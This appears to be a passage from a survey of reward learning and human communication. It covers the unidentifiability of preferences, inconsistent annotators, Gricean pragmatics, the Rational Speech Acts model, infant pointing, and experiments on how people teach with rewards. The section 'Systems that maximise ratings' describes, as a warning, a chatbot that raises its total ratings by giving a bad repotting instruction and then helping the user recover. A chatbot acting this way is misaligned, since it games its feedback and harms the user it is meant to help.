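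### Goals and mistakes that explain the same behaviour

If we dropped these assumptions, a system would have to learn from data both what a person wants and how she makes decisions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that this is impossible without further assumptions, citing a proof in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

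They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. A learner observes only the result, p(R). The basil's owner waters his plant every day until the leaves turn yellow. He may want a healthy plant and wrongly believe that more water is always better, or he may want the plant dead and know how to kill it. Both accounts predict the same watering. Every possible reward function is compatible with what he does, because some planner would always turn it into that behaviour. Watching him for longer would not help, since the proof already assumes that the learner knows what he would do in every situation.

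When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that this measure favours some absurd accounts. In one, the owner wants nothing and waters by fixed habit. In another, his only wish at each moment is to do exactly what he is doing. In a third, his only wish is not to do it, and he fails every time. Each account needs little more than a description of his behaviour, so its program is about as short as possible.

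Worse, if a sensible account (p, R) fits, so does its reverse (−p, −R), in which the owner has the opposite of his real desires and always does what serves those opposite desires worst. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program's length, but a machine that adopted the reversed account would work against everything he wants.

The claim that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible planner must include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is also very complicated, and the shortest way to generate it might include something like real goals and real biases. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture, and the mirror image is a problem even if that conjecture is false.

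People infer each other's aims and often agree about them. According to this argument, they can do so only because they share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested assumptions that might let a system infer people's biases along with their goals. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A Boltzmann-rational model doesn't distinguish between her underestimating the work and her wanting to finish even later. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They then add either the assumption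 that people are close to optimal or the assumption that the learner is given people's goals for some of the tasks. Either addition rules out the possibility that people have the opposite goals and plan as badly as possible.

The experiments, on simulated navigation tasks with artificial biases, had mixed results. Learning the planner sometimes recovered rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated the planner, and the approximation error reduced accuracy more than learning improved it, so an exact model with slightly wrong assumptions about the person did better.

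*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) accepts that reward learning needs some assumptions about the person giving feedback but argues that perfect optimality need not be one of them. A person's bias can even help the learner, provided the learner models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent always makes a detour to the larger of two rewards, so its path is the same whether the smaller one is worth something or nothing. A short-sighted agent goes for the smaller reward whenever it is worth something, so its path shows whether it values that reward.

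Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the model of the person is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one can add any amount to the reward for being in a state without changing the person's behavior, as long as one subtracts the discounted amount expected in the next state. The additions cancel along every path except for a constant that depends on the starting point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that observing the person in several environments can narrow the range of possible rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition that removes the ambiguity, which is that the learner knows of some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Assuming that doing nothing always earns zero reward would meet this condition.

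A system can also act sensibly without settling on one reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each comparison, demonstration or assumption as a constraint and keep every reward function that satisfies them all. The system then chooses the option whose worst result under any of those functions is least bad. A chatbot that could not tell whether the labeler wanted brevity or accuracy would give a short, correct answer. If even that choice might turn out badly, the developers know they need more feedback.

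### Whether there is a preference to find

All these methods assume that the person had a preference before being asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often may not have one. In the 1960s, survey researchers found that many people would answer a political question, then give an almost unrelated answer to the same question months later.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person had given to identical or similar items in two datasets. One dataset contained ratings of chatbot answers and the other contained ratings of how harmful prompts were, both on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20 per cent of pairs in the first dataset and 36 per cent in the second. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help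 overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a reworded version.

They sort annotations into four types. A non-attitude, like the ratings of the greeting, contains no information about values. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a careless reading of it. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may still waver. Of 44 cases in which someone's rating of an identical item changed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These counts depend on the researchers' own judgment about which items could give anyone a reason to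 prefer something.

Averaging over many people would remove most of the inconsistency if it were random, but in the harm data, the more inconsistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

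That is a large change from a step that might look like routine cleaning, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because her ratings have little room to vary. Consistency checks also miss a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developers meant informative.

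### Whose intention the click stands for

Whether that labeler has made a mistake depends on what the developers wanted from her. Coyne calls the three roles described in the previous section extension, evidence and authority. Evidence can concern either a fact or a community's views, and each calls for different labelers and questions.

| Role | What the developers infer | Whom they should recruit | A suitable question |
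|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? |
| Evidence of a fact | Whether the answer is true or harmful | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? |
| Evidence of public views | What a community believes or prefers | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? |
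| Authority | What the group decides | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to give this answer? |

OpenAI's researchers took the first approach in their 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. The same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence. As an example of authority, he cites jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups of people decide a question, and in what proportions.

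Authority cannot be combined with extension, because labelers hired for agreeing with the company cannot speak independently for the public. A company that claims otherwise may appear to hand over responsibility for its system while keeping control. Vague instructions cause a different problem. OpenAI asked labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. Some labelers may then guess at company policy while others give their own opinion, and the reward model fits a single score to both.

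Whether to filter out inconsistent annotators also depends on their role. If labelers are extending the designers' judgment or providing evidence, removing the erratic ones may improve the measurement. If they have authority, filtering takes away some people's votes, and whoever sets the consistency threshold helps decide any verdict that changes as a result.

None of these roles involves developers inferring what the basil's owner meant by his question. He may be among the members of the public whose general preferences the labels represent, but the system has to work out from his own words what he wants this evening.

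## How people work out what a speaker means

When the owner of a basil plant asks why its leaves are turning yellow, he is literally asking only for a cause. Most people would assume he also wants a remedy and suggest one without noticing that he hadn't asked for it. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how hearers get from what a speaker says to what he means. Their accounts differ mainly over how much the hearer must reason about the speaker's mind.

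### Grice's analysis of meaning

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) separates two uses of the word "mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles, but if the child turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean that. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean it if the conductor has miscounted. Yellow leaves mean overwatering in the first sense. The owner's question has meaning in the second sense, because he meant something by it.

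Grice builds his analysis of this other kind of meaning one condition at a time, starting with the idea that a speaker means something if he intends to make an audience believe it. But a man might leave someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene to make a detective believe that its owner is the murderer. He hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention. So Grice adds that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise his intention.

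That definition is still too broad. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and he intends her to recognize that intention. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her. Grice explains the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows a husband a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man, he will be just as suspicious as if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene should worry him only if he thinks whoever drew it was trying to inform him and not just doodling.

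On the finished analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends:

1. to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief or an action;
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this;
3. that recognition to help produce the effect.

Grice's analysis also covers requests. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at the driver, but only the wave depends on the driver recognising what the policeman wants. Grice also requires that this recognition give the audience a reason to respond, so if a man blushed uncontrollably whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt wouldn't mean anything.

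A labeler's click affects training whether or not anyone recognises what she was trying to achieve. In this respect, it is more like stopping a car by standing in the road than by waving, which works only if the driver understands that he is being asked to stop.

### The cooperative principle and implicature

This analysis explains what it is to mean something, but not how a hearer works out what a speaker means. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argues that hearers can work this out because conversation is usually cooperative. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at each stage. He makes this more specific with four groups of maxims, and notes that people expect much the same of someone who helps them mend a car or bake a cake.

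| Maxims | What a speaker should do | The same expectation of a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more | If I need four screws, you hand me four, and not two or six |
| Quality | Avoid saying what you believe is false or lack evidence for | If I need sugar, you don't hand me salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | While I am mixing the ingredients, you don't hand me a good book |
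| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | You make it clear what you are doing, and do it reasonably fast |

Speakers can convey things they haven't said, because hearers expect them to follow these maxims. Grice calls what they convey in this way a conversational implicature. In an example from *Logic and Conversation*, a driver standing beside his car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver could reason as follows:

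1. He has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. I have no reason to think he isn't cooperating.
3. His remark would be irrelevant unless he thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell.
4. He knows that I can work this out.
5. He has done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
6. So he intends me to think, or is at least willing to let me think, that I may be able to buy petrol there.

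To work this out, the driver needs to know the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and some background about garages. He also needs to assume that the passer-by knows all of this, and that each of them knows the other does.

Speakers can also break a maxim openly to imply something. For example, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and mentions only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The tutor must know that the reader wants more than this, and he knows the pupil well enough to provide it. Because he could have commented on the pupil's philosophy and didn't, the reader concludes that the tutor thinks the pupil is no good at it but would rather not write that down.

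### Relevance as effect and effort

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, agree with Grice that communication works by people expressing and recognising intentions, but they doubt that hearers need a cooperative principle or a set of maxims. They argue that people automatically look for information that is worth the effort of processing. A remark's relevance to someone increases with the worthwhile conclusions she can draw from it and decreases with the effort this takes.

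For example, Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, so she rings her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude everything she could from the vaguer answer, and more. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46." That answer has the same consequences, since 7² − 3 is 46, but Mary would have to do some arithmetic to work them out.

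Anyone who speaks to us is asking for our attention, so we can presume that the remark is worth the effort of understanding and is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to make. We can then consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is relevant enough. Stopping there is reasonable because a speaker who wants to be understood will try to choose words that bring the right interpretation to mind first.

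The accounts disagree about people who won't cooperate. Wilson and Sperber think someone can respond to a question with a pointed silence to communicate that she is unwilling to answer. They argue that Grice's account rules this out, because his implicatures depend on assuming that the speaker is cooperating, and refusing to answer isn't cooperative. A liar doesn't cooperate either, but he still wants his audience to understand him.

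Wilson and Sperber also cite experiments, including one in which researchers asked strangers in public for the time. The strangers tended to round the time or give the exact minute depending on subtle clues about why the questioner might need to know. Wilson and Sperber take this as evidence against a maxim of truthfulness, which would favour "11:58" over "12:00". A defender of Grice could reply that his maxims require speakers to give only as much information as the purpose requires.

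In a well-known reasoning puzzle, people see four cards showing 6, 4, E and A, and have to say which ones they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. The right choice is the 6 and the A, but most people choose the 6 alone or the 6 and the E. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) presented the rule as a statement by an engineer who had just repaired a machine that had been wrongly printing cards with a 6 and an A. Most people then chose correctly. The story made it easier to see why anyone would care about a 6 with an A on the back.

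The theory's weakness is that it has no absolute measure of effort or effect. It can predict which of two remarks is more relevant in clear cases like Mary's, but not in many others.

### Common ground

Both accounts assume that speaker and hearer draw on much the same background. The most important part of this background is their common ground, which is what they both take for granted and know they both take for granted. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark distinguished several sources of common ground. For example, two people may know that they are both looking at the same thing, or strangers from the same community may rely on what its members know.

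Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007), in *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, show how little a gesture conveys without shared context. In their example, a man and a woman who are friends are walking down the street talking about the weather when he stops and points to a bicycle leaning against a tree. He may be pointing out its colour or its saddle. He may want her to buy it, steal it for him, or know that her ex-boyfriend is nearby.

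It isn't enough for each of them to know the relevant fact separately. Suppose she has been thinking of buying a special type of tyre, and the bicycle has exactly that type. If she hasn't told anyone, she will probably assume he is pointing at something else, because she won't expect him to know. Even if he has found out by secretly reading her diary, she has no reason to think he means the tyres until they both know that he knows.

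People build common ground by talking, doing things together and attending to the same things. Suppose the basil's owner tells his flatmate on Monday that he is going away for two weeks. On Friday he points to the plant and raises his eyebrows, and she asks, "Every other day?" She has understood that he wants her to water it, but a visitor who didn't know about the trip would have seen only that he was pointing at the plant. If she had replied, "Yes, it does look a bit yellow," he would have known at once that she had misunderstood, and could have asked her in words. Such repairs matter because even a hearer who correctly follows the best possible procedure may not reach the intended meaning, as *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading* notes.

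### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice's maxims don't predict how confident a hearer should be in an interpretation. The Rational Speech Acts model does. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, replace the maxims with the assumption that speakers try to choose words that are useful to a listener. The model has three formulas, in which o is the object the speaker has in mind and u is what she says:

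Literal listener: L₀(o | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(o) × P(o)

Speaker: S(u | o) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(o | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(o | u) ∝ S(u | o) × P(o)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results need rescaling to add up to one. The literal listener considers only whether the word is true of each object, so ⟦u⟧(o) is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. P(o) is how likely the speaker was to pick out that object in the first place. The speaker prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the right object, and C(u) is the effort of saying the word. α measures how reliably she picks the most useful word. She is Boltzmann-rational, like the people in models of reward learning, except that she values an option for what it would tell someone. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer which object this speaker meant.

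*Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* uses the model to interpret one-word descriptions of a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose that she says "blue", that all three objects were equally likely beforehand, that saying a word takes no effort and that α is 1. A literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 50 per cent.

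| Object | Words that fit it | Chance the speaker says "blue" | Pragmatic listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue", "square" | 1/2 | 60% |
| Blue circle | "blue", "circle" | 1/3 | 40% |
| Green square | "green", "square" | 0 | 0% |

A speaker who means the blue square is equally likely to say "blue" or "square", because each word fits two objects. If she means the blue circle, "circle" would identify it for certain, while "blue" would give a literal listener only an even chance of picking it. She is therefore twice as likely to say "circle", which leaves a one in three chance of "blue". The chances of her saying "blue" for the square and the circle, one half and one third, are in the ratio 3 to 2, so a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 60 per cent and the blue circle 40 per cent. With a more reliable speaker (α = 3), the blue square's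 probability rises to 82 per cent.

Frank and Goodman tested the model in 2012 by asking people to divide 100 dollars between the objects in displays of this kind. Some people bet on which object a speaker meant by a word, others on which word a speaker would use, and others on which object she was likely to be talking about, without knowing her word. Goodman (2018) reports that the model's predictions matched listeners' average bets very closely (R² = 0.98).

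The same approach can handle remarks that aren't literally true. If a friend complains that her kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener has to work out both what it cost and what she means. A thousand dollars is an implausible price for a kettle, so she is more likely expressing her feelings about the price than stating it.

### Inferring goals from actions

Grice wanted to treat talking as one kind of purposeful behaviour, and psychologists have applied similar models to what people do without speaking. Inverse planning, which Baker and colleagues described in 2009, uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from their actions, based on how likely someone with each possible goal would be to act that way.

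Suppose a woman carries a jug of water across her kitchen, either to fill the kettle or to water the basil on the windowsill. She takes the route past the windowsill, which is two steps longer than the direct route to the kettle. If each step lowers her reward by one point and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she would take the longer route 12 per cent of the time if she wanted only to fill the kettle, and always if she wanted to water the basil. If the two goals were equally likely to begin with, the probability that she is going to water the basil is now 89 per cent.

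Reward learning from demonstrations makes the same kind of inference. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that the observer must already assume something about how people turn goals into actions applies to both. Wilson and Sperber argue that speech is harder still, because there are usually only a few things a person might sensibly do in a given situation but almost no limit to what she might mean. The blue square experiment avoids this problem by supplying a short list of objects and words. Goodman and Frank say it is still an open question how listeners come up with the alternatives in ordinary conversation.

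### How infants understand pointing

Infants begin to point at around 11 or 12 months, before most of them can say much. Some psychologists think they are only trying to get adults to do something or pay attention to them. Tomasello and colleagues argue that they are also trying to affect what adults know and feel. On their account, a person points to direct someone's attention to an object for a reason, and the other person works out the reason from what they share. This lets a gesture alone convey a specific meaning, provided the other person also expects it to be helpful.

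In one experiment, an adult hid a toy in one of two buckets as part of a game and then pointed to the right bucket. The 14-month-old infants could find the toy. In a control condition, the adult held her hand in the same shape and direction but seemed absorbed in examining her own wrist. The infants then failed to find the toy, so they needed more than the direction of her finger to locate it.

Another experiment varied the shared activity. When an adult and an 18-month-old were tidying up toys together and the adult pointed to a toy, the infant put it in the basket. When they had been stacking rings on a post, the infant responded to the same gesture by bringing the toy over to stack it. If an adult who hadn't been tidying up came in and pointed, infants didn't put the toy away. They mostly seemed to take her gesture as an invitation to look at it.

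These results show that infants use their history with a particular person to interpret her. They are weaker evidence that infants think about what they and the adult both know, because an infant might have learned to associate each adult with the game they had just been playing.

Infants also point to help others. In a study of 12-month-olds, an adult lost track of an object and began to search for it. The infants pointed to that object more often than to similarly misplaced objects that she didn't need. They didn't reach for it or whine, as they might have if they had wanted it for themselves.

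### Comparing children with apes

Chimpanzees are good at following gaze, but when an experimenter points to hidden food, they look where he is pointing and still don't work out that the food is there. *Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) describes an experiment by Hare and Tomasello that suggests why. In one condition, the experimenter helpfully pointed to the container with the food in it. In the other, he established himself as a competitor, then tried to reach the container through a hole too small for his arm. The two gestures looked similar, but the apes found the food only when he was competing with them.

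Tomasello and Carpenter suggest that the apes understood someone who wanted the food for himself but not someone who wanted to tell them where it was. However, the competitor was also visibly straining, and he didn't look back and forth between the ape and the food. The apes may have responded to his effort without understanding anything about his motive.

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) gave children aged 18 and 24 months and three young chimpanzees a series of tasks that required a partner. Partway through each task, the adult partner stopped taking part. Children of both ages tried to get him to rejoin by communicating with him, whereas the chimpanzees never did and mostly tried to finish the task alone. Tomasello and Carpenter infer that the children had formed a joint goal with him, which would be a form of shared intention. Three chimpanzees are too few to show much about the species,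 especially since humans raised all three.

### Whether people really reason this way

The driver's reasoning about the garage has six steps, and few drivers would be aware of taking any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* observes that people process implicatures all the time, mostly without noticing. If someone says "Could you close the door?", we just close it. Grice allowed for this, writing in 1957 that speakers rarely formulate their intentions explicitly, and in 1975 that a hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively as long as an argument could replace the intuition. His steps show why an interpretation is justified without settling how the hearer reached it.

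Full Gricean understanding requires a hearer to recognise that the speaker intends her to recognise an intention. Wilson and Sperber doubt that two-year-olds can do this with general reasoning about minds, since children that age fail standard tests of whether they understand that someone else can have a false belief. They propose a specialised, largely innate mental mechanism that looks for relevant interpretations without working through these layers of intention.

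Tomasello and colleagues are also cautious about how much young children understand. Adults sometimes hide their intentions, as when a guest puts his empty wine glass where the host will see it but avoids seeming to ask for more. One- and two-year-olds don't appear to do this, so there is little evidence that they fully understand the difference between informing someone openly and influencing them in secret. The researchers think infants may have a simpler version of this understanding, since they make sure they have an adult's attention before pointing and treat some gestures as "for" them.

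Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, also argues that adding more layers of reasoning about each other's minds may not produce joint attention. In his example, John and Jane are in a lecture theatre, each watching a dog on the lawn outside. Jane secretly notices that John is watching it, John secretly notices her noticing, and she secretly notices that too. They could go on like this without ever watching the dog together, but they would be watching it together as soon as they caught each other's eye and smiled. Laing concludes that joint attention rests on people's ability to catch and direct each other's attention, which is more basic than reasoning about minds. If he is right, infants could share attention with an adult before learning to reason about it.

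Adults can reason about other people's reasoning, but usually not very far. The pragmatic listener in the shapes game thinks about a speaker who thinks about a literal listener. Goodman and Frank report that in several experiments, people did no better than chance when the answer required more levels than this. In a later study with a more complicated task, about 15 per cent of participants reasoned more deeply.

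Even when the model predicts people's choices correctly, it may not show how any individual thinks. *Article for November*, a commentary on probabilistic models of this kind, describes 180 people who had to say which object the word "green" fitted best. A third chose a green square and two thirds a green circle. Each person might have thought the circle twice as likely as the square, or 120 might have been sure of the circle and 60 sure of the square. A model that predicts the overall split would fit both cases.

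Goodman and Frank say their model describes the problem that listeners solve, but that it is unclear which mental process might solve it. The calculations become unmanageable when there are many possible words and meanings, yet people usually understand each other very quickly. So the model is good evidence about which information affects people's interpretations, but poor evidence that they use its formulas.

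### What human inference uses

Whatever the mental process is, listeners rely on what else the speaker could have said and on their common ground with her. They also assume she is trying to help, and rely on being able to clear up misunderstandings.

Adults usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", because the speaker could have said "all". But in one study, most five-year-olds accepted that "some of the horses" had jumped over a fence when all three had. Even three-year-olds, however, can draw similar conclusions when the alternatives are simple objects in front of them. Goodman and Frank discuss the possibility that the five-year-olds could make the inference but didn't think of the word "all".

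A listener who assumes that a speaker wants to help still has to work out what she thinks would help. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated speakers who sent one message to a listener choosing between objects of different values. Speakers who aimed only to give accurate information always told the truth, and the listener chose the best object 50 per cent of the time. Speakers who aimed to get the listener to choose that object succeeded 77 per cent of the time, but only a third of their messages were true. Their exaggerations also made the listener's choices slightly worse, on average, when the listener used the same beliefs to choose from other sets of objects.

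Common ground includes what the hearer knows about the speaker's knowledge. When a speaker says that some of the letters had cheques inside, the hearer can conclude that the others had none if he knows she has opened them all, but not if he knows she has opened only a few. In an experiment that varied how much the speaker had seen, people's judgments changed as the Rational Speech Acts model predicted.

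Children start repairing misunderstandings early. When a 12-month-old points to something and the adult responds enthusiastically to a different object nearby, the infant points again. By 30 months, children who ask for something will correct an adult who misunderstands them, even if they got what they wanted by luck. The basil labeler can't make such corrections because she never sees what the reward model learned from her click.

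## Praise, punishment and words as deliberate signals

Unlike the basil labeler, someone training a dog can see how the dog interprets her feedback and respond. Suppose she gives the dog a biscuit for coming when she calls. The biscuit could be an incentive to come next time, or a message that coming was the right thing to do. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which kind of learner people's rewards and punishments would teach, one that treats them as incentives or one that treats them as messages.

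### Two kinds of learner

A reward maximiser treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action by the feedback it gets now, plus the feedback it can expect later if it goes on to act as profitably as possible:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + max over π of E[γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, f₀ is the feedback on that action, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on later actions. Rewards are positive and punishments negative. The discount γ makes later feedback count less, and π is the policy the learner follows after taking a. In each situation, the learner takes the action with the highest Q.

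A signal reader treats feedback as evidence about π*, the policy that the teacher wants it to learn. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The history h contains every action so far and its feedback, and the product runs over all these actions. In the simplest case, the likelihood describes a teacher who rewards correct actions and punishes incorrect ones. For each action, the learner adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend it, then takes the action with the highest total.

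For example, a signal reader might start with even odds on whether it should go forward or back. It assumes that its teacher praises 90 per cent of right moves and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If she praises it for going forward, the probability that forward is right rises to 90 per cent. If she praises the same move again, it rises to about 99 per cent.

If the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever once, both learners end up pressing the lever, so we can't tell from a teacher's feedback which kind of learner it suits. The difference appears only in tasks where one action leads to another.

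### The dog that never goes in

Suppose a path of three steps leads from the garden gate to the house. The owner's praise for each step towards the house is worth 1 to the dog, her scolding for each step back is worth −0.5, and the lesson ends when the dog goes inside. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

When the dog reaches the last tile before the door, it can go in, earn 1 and finish. Or it can step back, lose 0.5, step forward again, earn 1, and keep doing this for ever, which is worth:

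(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.4 / 0.19 ≈ 2.1

A reward maximiser therefore walks back and forth outside the door, while a learner that treats the same praise and scolding as signals learns that moving forward is correct on every tile, and goes in.

Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain in reward. The owner could break it by scolding more severely (in this example, by more than 0.71 a step) or by saving her praise for when the dog goes inside. A teacher who expected the learner to maximise reward would have to make some change like this, so if people leave the cycles in place, they aren't designing their feedback for such a learner.

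### What people did with virtual dogs

In the experiments, people taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house four steps away without entering the flowerbeds. In the first set, each participant saw 24 moves, one for every possible step in the garden, each by a different dog. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by two praises, to nothing. Ho and colleagues could then use each person's own view of what dogs like to check for cycles.

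Of 39 participants, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that earns a net reward. In one six-step loop, the dog walks up the path and returns through the flowerbeds. This loop earned the dog a total of 1.20 on average, with each step scored between −1 and 1. Another 80 people used a scale with only physical treatment, from shock to biscuit, or only words. The choice of scale made no detectable difference.

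Of the 39 people, 15 more or less labeled each move as right or wrong, but 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Neither account had predicted this second pattern, though it also lets a dog gain rewards by walking back and forth.

People might start with generous praise and withdraw it as the dog improves, which would eventually remove the cycles. The second set of experiments tested this with a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule regardless of feedback. After two days of perfect performance, the six-step loop still earned 0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the loop's average was 0.19, no longer distinguishable from zero. People had reduced their rewards for correct steps over time, though not to zero. This result is the weakest part of the case against treating feedback as reward to be maximized. Ho and colleagues reply that other cycles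 may have remained, and that someone trying to remove this one could easily have stopped it from earning a net reward.

In the third set of experiments, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Each of 540 people trained one of six learners, four of which were versions of a reward maximiser and two of a signal reader. For a third of the people, the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking mud onto a white carpet. People taught all six learners to stay on the path, but only the signal readers reliably went on to finish the task, while the reward maximisers kept pacing back and forth. Simulated teachers that saved a large reward for the goal could train all six, so the task was possible for every learner.

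People also didn't cut their rewards when a learner exploited them. In one experiment, they gave more reward to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. In general, people were worse at training learners that were better at maximising reward.

This is strong evidence that people don't naturally give feedback suited to a reward maximiser, but weaker evidence that they intend to communicate in Grice's sense. An owner who praised anything that looked like progress, without considering what the dog would conclude, would create the same cycles. Ho and colleagues cite experiments that come closer to showing such an intention. When people punished someone who had wronged them, they were satisfied only if the offender showed that he had understood the punishment as a message. Feedback can also be both a reward and a message. A biscuit, for example, is a good sign of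 approval partly because dogs like biscuits.

### Systems that maximise ratings

These experiments are a warning to anyone who builds a system that treats people's ratings as rewards and maximises their sum over a series of steps. Suppose a chatbot guides the basil's owner through repotting the plant, and he rates each message, giving a thumbs-up when things improve and a milder thumbs-down when they get worse. A chatbot that maximised the total could raise it by giving him a bad instruction and then helping him recover from it.

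Engineers can prevent such cycles by making the system maximize only the next rating, but then it can't use feedback to plan further ahead. Ho and colleagues report that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create cycles by mistake. They also cite two projects in which people found machines easier to teach when the machines interpreted feedback as signals.

The analogy doesn't hold for the basil labeler's comparison. Each answer gets one score, and training doesn't continue the conversation past it, so the chatbot has no earlier position to return to. She also doesn't pay anything for either answer. The reward model uses her choice as evidence, much as someone reading a signal would, and developers maximise reward only when they train the policy. Choosing between two finished answers is a single action, so we can't infer from the dog experiments whether she means her click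 as a signal. The reward model errors described in earlier sections, such as favouring lists, have other causes.

### What teachers write

Dog owners signal with biscuits because dogs don't understand much else. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what people do when they can use words. They had 104 pairs of people play a ten-level game. One player steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The other could see what the shapes were worth and sent chat messages after each level.

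| Kind of feedback | Example from the game | What it is about | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | What the learner just did | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | A feature of the shapes | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | What the learner should have done | 6% |

An episode could contain more than one kind of feedback. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. The game probably made imperatives rare, since it is much easier to say that pink squares are valuable than to describe the best route. Most earlier systems accepted only one kind of feedback, so they would have missed much of what these teachers wrote.

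Sumers and colleagues built a learner that could use all three. It gives each message a sentiment score, works out which kinds of shape the message is about, and assumes that:

sentiment = Σ share(k) × w(k) + noise

Here w(k) is how much the teacher values shapes of kind k, and share(k) is the fraction of the message that concerns them. Suppose the robot has just collected three pink squares and a blue circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. The learner infers that 0.75 times the value of a pink square plus 0.25 times the value of a blue circle is about 17. It can't yet tell which shape she liked. If she had written that pink squares were good, the learner could have assigned all the credit to them.

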